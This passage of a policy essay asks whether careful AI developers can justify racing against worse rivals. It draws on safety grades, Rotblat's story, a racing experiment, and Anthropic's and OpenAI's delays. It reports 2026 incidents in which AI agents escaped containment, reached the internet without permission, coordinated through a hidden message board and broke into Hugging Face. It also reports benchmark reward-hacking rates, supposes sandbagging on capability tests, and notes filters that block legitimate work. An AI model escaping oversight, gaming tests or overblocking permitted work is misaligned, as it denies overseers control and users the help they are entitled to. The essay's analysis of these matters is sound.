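| 3 months | 1.7 points |
| 6 months | 0.8 points |
| 12 months | 0.4 points |

At 1.7 points a month, a year of delay would lower the risk by 20 points. If the risk after the company leaves is only 20%, a year's delay would have to remove all of it, which few people would believe. But if the risk is 35% with the company and 40% without it, a year's delay would only have to halve the risk. People who think AI is very dangerous may therefore reasonably want a careful company to leave, even when they agree with it about how much worse its rivals are.

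In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make models safer. He also thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. On this view, a month of delay is more useful now than it was then. But when a company simply leaves, its rivals decide how to use the extra time. In a coordinated slowdown, every company could commit to spending it on safety.

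Leaving may raise the risk by less than 5 points, because the remaining companies might take more care with one fewer competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, safety was higher with fewer teams. If leaving raised the risk by only 3 points, a three-month delay that lowered it by 1 point a month would offset the increase. But rivals that took over the company's staff and chips might make up the lost time in a few weeks. Leaving would then increase the risk on almost any assumption about how much a month of delay lowers it.

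### Rotblat and the German bomb

Few people have had better reason than the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat to think that someone worse would build a technology if they did not. He joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He disliked the idea of the weapon, but he feared that German scientists would build one and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it.

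Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team at Los Alamos, told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat recalled why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to postpone any debate about its use until they knew. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is one man's memory of a private conversation 41 years earlier, but the project certainly continued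 after its original reason was gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and in August dropped two on Japan, which was nowhere near having one.

Those who stayed could have argued that there was still a worse rival, since Stalin would eventually have had a bomb whether or not the Americans built one. But by racing against Germany, the Americans had made it easier for the Soviet Union to catch up. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Soviets detailed information from Los Alamos, and their first bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

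Rotblat's departure probably didn't delay the bomb. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so he could not set an example for them. AI researchers can be more open. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly announced his resignation in September 2026, and Alberto thinks safety concerns went mainstream afterwards. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. A laboratory can replace one researcher fairly easily, but it would have more trouble replacing a large part of its staff at once.

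Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that condition concerns the technology rather than rivals. If a company's only stated reason for building AI was a worse rival, and that rival gave up or fell hopelessly behind, the company would have to stop, as Rotblat did.

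## Is the leading developer safer than its rivals?

Rotblat left Los Alamos because he learned that there was no German bomb. AI companies rarely get such clear information about their rivals. A company that builds AI because it thinks others would be less careful may be wrong about them even if it is right about itself.

Nobody can measure the safety gap directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. People instead compare companies' policies, such as a promise to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and their practices, such as running that test and holding back a model that fails it. These comparisons don't show how much the chance of catastrophe falls. A company could be well ahead of its rivals in both policy and practice and still make little difference to the risk, because its test may miss the danger or a terrorist may use another company's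 model.

### Grades for nine companies

The newest broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well, against absolute standards, and chose how much weight to give each indicator.

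The table below leaves out three of the six areas: current harms, governance and information sharing.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
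| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

In the index, the safety frameworks category covers published policies, while risk assessment covers the tests that companies actually run. Existential safety covers their preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and is the category closest to catastrophic risk. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is clearest in governance, where it got a B and OpenAI a C. The two got the same letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety. The index therefore supports the claim that Anthropic has better policies and is more open about them, but it gives little support to the claim that catastrophe would be much less likely if Anthropic led the frontier instead of OpenAI.

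The gap between the top three and the rest is much larger. One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, so the gap doesn't follow national borders. xAI scored below two Chinese companies overall, though it did better on frameworks and risk assessment.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so a company that does good work in private can look the same as one that does none. It also says it could not check most of what companies told it or assess how well they protect their model weights. The overall grade also covers watermarking, privacy and whether a company answered the institute's survey, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

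The index also has no direct evidence on how much the models increase the danger. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm. The reviewers worried about "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

Tests of how models behave rely less on company documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. In tests of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, two Anthropic models 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But two other Google models were the hardest to manipulate with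 malicious instructions hidden in material they read. These attacks succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

Which company looks safest therefore depends on the test. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, which gives some support to worries about open-weight rivals. But a model that rarely cheats on 25 test scenarios might still be dangerous in a situation the tests didn't cover.

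### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

The attack on Hugging Face in July is evidence about practice that the index could not include, because the reviewers' evidence ended in early June. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, describes the attack in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026). About two months before the attack, models that OpenAI was training found a way to reach the internet without permission. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand how significant this was.

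The agents' activity crashed the service they had compromised. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. The agents later regained access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. If this account is right, OpenAI missed a warning.

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached outside systems during tests in 2026. These four companies have the highest grades in the index, so a good safety reputation was evidently not enough to keep a model contained. But we can't tell which company was the most careful by counting incidents. Suppose company A runs 10,000 risky tests, models escape ten times, and A discovers nine of the escapes. Company B runs 1,000 tests, models escape five times, and B discovers one. If both publish what they find, A will report nine incidents and B only one, although models were five times as likely to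 escape in B's tests.

A company that never tests whether its models can hack will have no accidents in such tests, and one with weaker models may have few. Comparing how long each company took to notice a problem, whether it had ignored warnings, and what it changed afterwards would be more useful than counting accidents. That comparison is hard to make fairly without equal access to every company's records.

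### They can't all be the most careful

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as supposedly safer alternatives to an existing laboratory, and both still claim to take unusual care. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a company run as Anthropic aims to be could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The same day, OpenAI said that in September it had paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

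If four companies each say that they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. An outsider who knows nothing else about them should give each claim no more than a 25% chance of being true. The founders may all be sincere. But they know their own intentions directly and their rivals' mostly from gossip, and people who start AI companies for safety reasons will tend to be unusually confident in their own judgement or distrustful of everybody else's. As a group, they will probably overestimate how much safer they are than their rivals.

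Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they have heard of people who said they were so frightened of Demis Hassabis that they had to start their own AI companies to beat him. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who have dealt with the heads of all the leading laboratories, consider Hassabis the least bad of them. They say they have little confidence in this judgement and that the frightened founders may know something they don't.

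For the argument to work, a company only has to be more careful than whoever would lead if it stopped. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI had quit then, Anthropic would probably have led, a slight improvement by the institute's grades. OpenAI could point to xAI as a worse rival, but it would also have to show that xAI would overtake Anthropic. Anthropic could make the argument against OpenAI, though its grade is only 0.38 points higher.

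A neutral judge of these claims would need to run the same tests on every company's most capable models, including those used only internally. The judge would also need to see failed tests and incident records, speak privately to employees, publish freely and take no money from the companies. Current arrangements fall well short of this. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

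On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would study its systems from inside. This is closer to what a judge would need. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz welcomes such commitments but says the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the laboratories have intellectual property to protect.

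Evaluators who work inside OpenAI learn only about OpenAI. To compare it with Anthropic, they would need the same access there and permission from both companies to publish the comparison. They would still have to estimate how much each company's precautions reduce the chance of catastrophe, which depends as much on theory as on evidence.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A company that wants to lead only because it is careful should be willing to give way to a more careful one. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter, saying it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case. The text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gives the typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

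The clause's status is now unclear. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it kept the promise along with the rest of the Charter, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. In April 2026, Altman set out five new principles in OpenAI's *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) reported that they omitted the promise to step aside. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, the principles state only that OpenAI may sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. That is much weaker, because companies can collaborate on safety and still race. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in late June 2026, so it had apparently not withdrawn the promise altogether.

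OpenAI's failure to step aside so far doesn't prove that its promise was insincere. The clause applies only if another project is both safety-conscious and closer to AGI, and OpenAI may believe that none has met both conditions. But OpenAI itself decides whether a project qualifies, and a company that always considers itself the most careful will never have to give way, even if its promise was sincere. The clause would be a much better test if a neutral judge made that decision.

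Someone could also drop the promise for a respectable reason, because they don't want any single project to win, even a very careful one. Altman wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. In November, OpenAI said it wanted many companies to succeed and not a race with a sole winner. But this reasoning also weakens the case for OpenAI's own leadership. If no one should have that power, a company can't justify its lead just by saying it would be more responsible than its rivals.

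### How falling behind affects care

Even if a neutral judge ranked the companies correctly, the ranking could be out of date within months. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some now made their precautions depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

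An experiment published in July 2026 suggests how competition might have this effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 units, which tied players split.

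Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but they raised the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. Two players who always chose Safe would split the prize of 100 equally. If one of them chose Unsafe in one of the nine rounds, that player would win all 100 and, in the 60% version, have less than a 7% chance of losing it.

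Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A player's general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The results about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers turned to after these predictions failed.

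The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

Falling behind mattered less, and the evidence for it is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

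These numbers are not a reliable guide to how AI companies would behave. The players were individuals with small sums at stake and no boards, regulators or reputations to consider. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Players also earned more per round when both chose Unsafe than when both chose Safe, so they had more reason to rush than companies that would both prefer to slow down. Since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how people would behave without one. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, helped fund the work.

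If companies behave somewhat like this, the experiment supports the objection that a rule which shortens the careful developer's lead may also make it less careful. But then part of the leader's care comes from being ahead, and a rival that took the lead might become more careful too, so comparing the companies as they are today would exaggerate the safety gap. Copying is the better-supported finding, and it favours rules that cover everyone.

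### Can any developer be careful enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think these comparisons hardly matter. In their book, they argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what goals the systems will end up with, and that humanity would get no second chance after a mistake with superintelligence. They agree with the companies that rivals would carry on. They write in the book's supplement that if OpenAI shut down, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or somebody else "would destroy the world in its stead". They conclude that governments should agree on a worldwide halt, and that the companies should have no say in it.

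People who hold this view accept that someone else will build the technology but reject premise 3, that the leader's care largely decides the outcome. In the earlier model, c and w would both be very high and close together.

Amodei replies to this kind of pessimism that developers can change the risk. He recalls people talking as though building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". In his view, whether someone can use a model to make a weapon depends on how its developer builds and tests safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI could also help defend against AI that others have built carelessly. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

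The disagreement matters a lot to the argument against rules. The risks in this table are invented, and the last column assumes a rule whose only effect is to lower the careful developer's chance of leading by 20 percentage points.

| View | Risk if the careful developer leads | Risk if the worse rival leads | Safety gap | Increase in risk from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care hardly helps | 95% | 97% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
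| Care helps a great deal | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 3.6 points |

Good evidence supports a modest version of Amodei's view. The tests of reward hacking show that developers' choices, or at least their results, differ greatly. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that this will remain true of superintelligence. He complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes it, or why Anthropic would notice if it were no longer true.

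Several of the institute's reviewers share that doubt. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the hope of making AI safe by looking inside it, because "detection is not prevention". Careful work on today's models is therefore weak evidence for a low c when models become far more capable, though care may still help and better methods may turn up.

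Amodei's reply is also hard to use against regulation. A law could require every developer to take most of the precautions he lists, and he says himself that developers may have to be "required" to hold a model back. Someone who opposed such a law on safety grounds would have to think that care matters a great deal but that a law can't require the important part of it. That may be partly true, since a law can make a company keep records of what its agents do but can't easily make an engineer who finds the agents leaving each other messages realise what that means.

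## Does a lead get used for safety?

A company that is ahead can spare staff for safety work more easily than one that is struggling to catch up. For example, an engineer who finds agents leaving each other messages is more likely to work out what they are doing if her employer can give her two weeks to investigate. The leader may also reduce risk if its rivals copy its precautions. Premise 3 depends on the leader doing at least one of these things in practice. Some precautions require no extra time, but a company doesn't need a lead to take those.

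### How quickly a lead runs out

Suppose the careful developer is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and delays its next model by six weeks to improve security. The delay uses just under half of its lead, leaving it seven weeks ahead. A second such delay would leave it one week ahead, and a third would put it behind.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who defends leading on safety grounds. A company that never slows down, for fear of being overtaken, gets no extra time for safety from its lead, but slowing down means giving up the lead that was supposed to keep the worse rival out.

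A company can get around the dilemma by using part of its lead for safety and then rebuilding it. If it gains a week on its rival every two months, it can spend six weeks a year on safety and keep the same lead. But to gain those weeks it has to move faster than the rival for the rest of the year, and the rival may speed up in response.

A company may also reasonably save its lead for later, when models are more dangerous and there is more to learn from a delay. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that is saving its lead from one that will never use it for safety. It would help if the company said in advance what would make it stop.

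Commercial pressure discourages using a lead for safety. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, and that the company had committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however business goes. A six-week delay is expensive when most revenue comes from such new models. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't easily stop them from slowing down.

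### A promise that depends on being ahead

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule for when it would pause training. As Semafor describes it, the company would stop once its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's new pledge is to delay dangerous AI only for as long as it thinks it is well ahead of its rivals. The July revision of Anthropic's policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

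This is a coherent answer to the dilemma, since the company would use its lead for safety until the lead ran out. There is also a reasonable case for dropping the old trigger. A developer may be unable to prove that its model is safe long before anyone can prove that it is dangerous. If it stopped alone during that period, it might fall behind without persuading anyone else to stop.

But American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and sometimes level, so the promise may not apply when it is most needed. Anthropic is free to carry on in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has to guess what its rivals have not yet released. A company in that position that wanted to continue could probably use a rumour about a rival to justify it.

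### The models Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best example of using a lead for safety began in the same month as the policy change. Amodei described it in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had published a list of the company's failings. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners, to help them secure their systems. He thinks this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

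Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that. In June, Anthropic's best public model was only about level with OpenAI's, so if Anthropic had been several months ahead in February, the public saw little of that lead by the summer. The partners also benefited, if Anthropic is right about the security bugs that Firefox's developers fixed in April. A follower could not have given them the same benefit, because a head start helps defenders much less once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. The precaution had limits, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

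Holding back a release is different from slowing down development. Anthropic had the Mythos models throughout those months and could use them in its own research while customers could not. Such a delay can cost a company revenue without slowing the race much. It gives outsiders time to prepare for criminals who might misuse the model, but it does not by itself protect against a model that gets out of control inside the laboratory.

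### Six weeks and fourteen days

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 affects development more directly. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Small-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

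Anthropic also made a real effort to staff the work, though with a modest share of its employees. According to Mynavi News, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related tasks in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. If these groups don't overlap, they total perhaps 300 people, or about 6% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at the end of September.

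Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, the delay is a better example of using a lead for safety than a pause after an accident would be. But the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus described a delay of more than a month and gave the risk of theft of weights and intellectual property as the reason. This is probably the same delay. Preventing theft makes the world safer if the thief would be reckless, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company had a commercial reason to delay too.

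Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the dates. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice, since the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. That objection is weaker than it looks, because delaying pretraining affects the following year's products.

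The stock market's reaction is also inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which would be surprising if investors expected the delay to cost the company a lot. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

Outsiders know more about how fast Anthropic was moving before it slowed down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range: 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so other researchers can't fully check the estimate.

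METR's estimate helps show how much a six-week delay slows a company down. If all progress stopped for six weeks of a 26-week half-year, the company would have 20 weeks left. At double speed, it would make as much progress in those 20 weeks as it made in 40 weeks the year before, so over the half-year it would still average about one and a half times last year's pace. At the bottom of METR's range, the delay would bring it back to last year's pace. Anthropic stopped only pretraining, not all its research, so the true effect is probably smaller.

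Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use.

This probably delays research by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 20% faster. In 14 days without it, they do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so they lose a little over two days. On the same assumption, they would lose 10 to 15 days during the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. They would lose more if each new model sped up research by much more than the last, which is also when the wait would be most useful.

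Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and that nobody outside the company checks whether it observes the 14 days. Even in good faith, safety work is hard to separate from product work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI suspended some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), reinforcement learning aimed at deployment stopped for two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't resolve the alert within that time, the system automatically pauses the activity, Fortune reports.

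In September an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. According to Business Standard, the company then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. OpenAI has given no figure that outsiders could check for how far the pause set it back against competitors. It still shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, although a pause in training might take months to affect released models.

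The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 1 December, Gray Swan's tracker included results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI probably lost only weeks or a couple of months.

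These decisions show that a company can stop in the middle of a race. They are weaker evidence that leading makes a company safer, because one in fifth place would also have to respond if its agents broke into other people's computers. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments after its models escaped during evaluations. These incidents gave both companies a reason to stop whether or not they were ahead, though a lead may make it easier to stop for longer.

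### What a voluntary delay says about a compulsory one

If Anthropic can wait six weeks while its rivals carry on, waiting six weeks should be easier when they have to wait too. The table assumes that the careful developer starts 13 weeks ahead of an American rival and 39 weeks ahead of a Chinese one. Thirty-nine weeks is the midpoint of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the upper end of the American lead.

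| Who delays by six weeks | Lead over the American rival | Lead over the Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| The careful developer alone | 7 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Both American companies | 13 weeks | 33 weeks |
| All three companies | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |

An American law doesn't help the careful developer against the Chinese company, but it does no more harm than the voluntary delay did. Against the American rival, the developer is six weeks better off under the law than when it waits alone. A company that has accepted the voluntary delay in the second row therefore can't object to the law in the third row on the grounds that it would lose its lead.

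This reasoning holds only if the compulsory delay is about as long as the voluntary one. A six-month delay would cut the lead over the Chinese company from 39 weeks to 13, and we can't infer from Anthropic's six-week delay that it could accept that. We also can't assume that other companies could accept the same delay as Anthropic.

The delays also have to affect the companies equally. Suppose the careful developer waits six weeks voluntarily, and Congress then requires every company to wait six weeks before its next training run. If the rival began a long run just before the law took effect, it loses nothing for now. The careful developer has lost 12 weeks and is only one week ahead. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting voluntary delays towards the requirement. Otherwise, a company that expected a law would have a reason not to slow down early.

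A company may also prefer to delay alone because customers and recruits would admire it for waiting. A law that makes everyone wait would remove that advantage, so it could leave the company in a worse relative position even if its technical lead stayed the same. But a company that opposed the law for this reason would be protecting its reputation, and could hardly claim to be protecting the public from a worse rival.

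### The race to the top

A company that uses its lead to work on safety makes its own systems safer. Amodei hopes the race to the top will make other companies' systems safer too. He is counting on competition for staff and customers, pressure from the media, and detailed reports about risk that help the public oversee the industry.

His main evidence is still that rivals take an interest in a practice after hearing from a few recruits that it drew them to Anthropic. This is plausible, and he is in a good position to observe it. But he doesn't name the practices or say how many companies adopted them, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

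Mowshowitz likes the idea and thinks its effects are usually good, but he worries that rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit in there, so they have a reason to praise whatever the company cares about, and they may then repeat that praise to a rival.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that the example Anthropic sets isn't worth the hurry it causes. The hurry might be worth it if the example were good enough to make superintelligence safe. But he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so rivals who matched them would reach superintelligence sooner and still be unable to control it.

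Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company redacted METR's report partly because the details might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Keeping the details secret limits one kind of acceleration, but rivals can still see how good Anthropic's models are and hurry in response.

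In his November essay, Amodei accepts Mowshowitz's other point, that a company can still run the race to the top from second place. In his reply to Calvin, he had said that the forces are "hugely more effective" at the frontier and that he had learned this repeatedly. The two statements are compatible, because a company can be at the frontier without being first. Neither supports the remark on Calvin's list that "you can't do safety from second place", which came from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better.

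In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken the top score on Epoch AI's index earlier that month, so Anthropic was slightly behind when it got its main rival to copy a safety practice. Anthropic was close enough to the front to be taken seriously, and the recent attack on Hugging Face had put OpenAI under pressure anyway. Still, the episode is some evidence that a company needs to be near the frontier to have influence, but doesn't need to lead.

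Influence can also lower standards. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker safety framework for legal compliance alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If rivals follow a company they regard as careful, they may copy its exceptions too, and a loophole is easier to defend when Anthropic already has one.

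The practices most likely to spread are those that attract staff and customers without taking much time or money. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons have had trouble spreading. They are so strict that they also block legitimate work, and Amodei says in his reply to Calvin that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive filters instead of matching Anthropic's. A law that required every developer to use strict filters would remove that selling point, at least among the companies it covered.

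## Do rules fall hardest on careful developers?

A law that required strict filters against biological weapons would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, which already has such filters. Premise 4, the uneven burden, requires instead that rules slow the careful developer more than its rivals. That could happen because the rivals are abroad, cheat, or are a different size.

### Where an uneven burden could come from

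Foreign rivals gain on the careful developer if the law doesn't cover them. Which companies a law covers depends partly on how legislators write it. A company can escape a law on businesses based in California by moving to Texas. But it can escape a law on businesses that sell in California only by giving up its customers there, and the same is true of a foreign company. A Chinese laboratory that doesn't want Californian customers can still ignore both laws.

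Domestic rivals may cheat. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Carmakers that met the limits honestly had to pay for better equipment. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or leave a bad result out of its report. Vague rules can put careful companies at a disadvantage even when nobody cheats, because their lawyers may read "reasonable care" more strictly than a careless company's lawyers do.

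Some compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $5 million set of tests takes 5% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $100 million, but only 0.05% at one that brings in $10 billion. Fixed costs therefore put a careful developer at a disadvantage if it is smaller than its rivals and at an advantage if it is larger.

But the careful developer has usually done some of the work already. Suppose a rule requires six weeks of tests before each release. The careful developer already spends six weeks on its own tests, while a rival of the same size spends one week on some of the same tests.

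| What the rule requires | Extra weeks for the careful developer | Extra weeks for the rival | Change in the careful developer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer's own tests | 0 | 5 | +5 weeks |
| Half its own tests, half new ones | 3 | 5 | +2 weeks |
| Only new tests | 6 | 6 | None |
| The careful developer's own tests, but the rival escapes the rule | 0 | 0 | None |
| Only new tests, and the rival escapes the rule | 6 | 0 | −6 weeks |

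The careful developer loses ground only in the last row, where the rule requires something new and the rival escapes it. In the first two rows, the careful developer gains ground, so its chance of leading rises while its rival becomes safer. The table assumes that the careful developer keeps its old tests alongside the new ones. If it drops the old tests to save time, it keeps more of its lead but may become less safe.

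### SB 1047 and the letters about it

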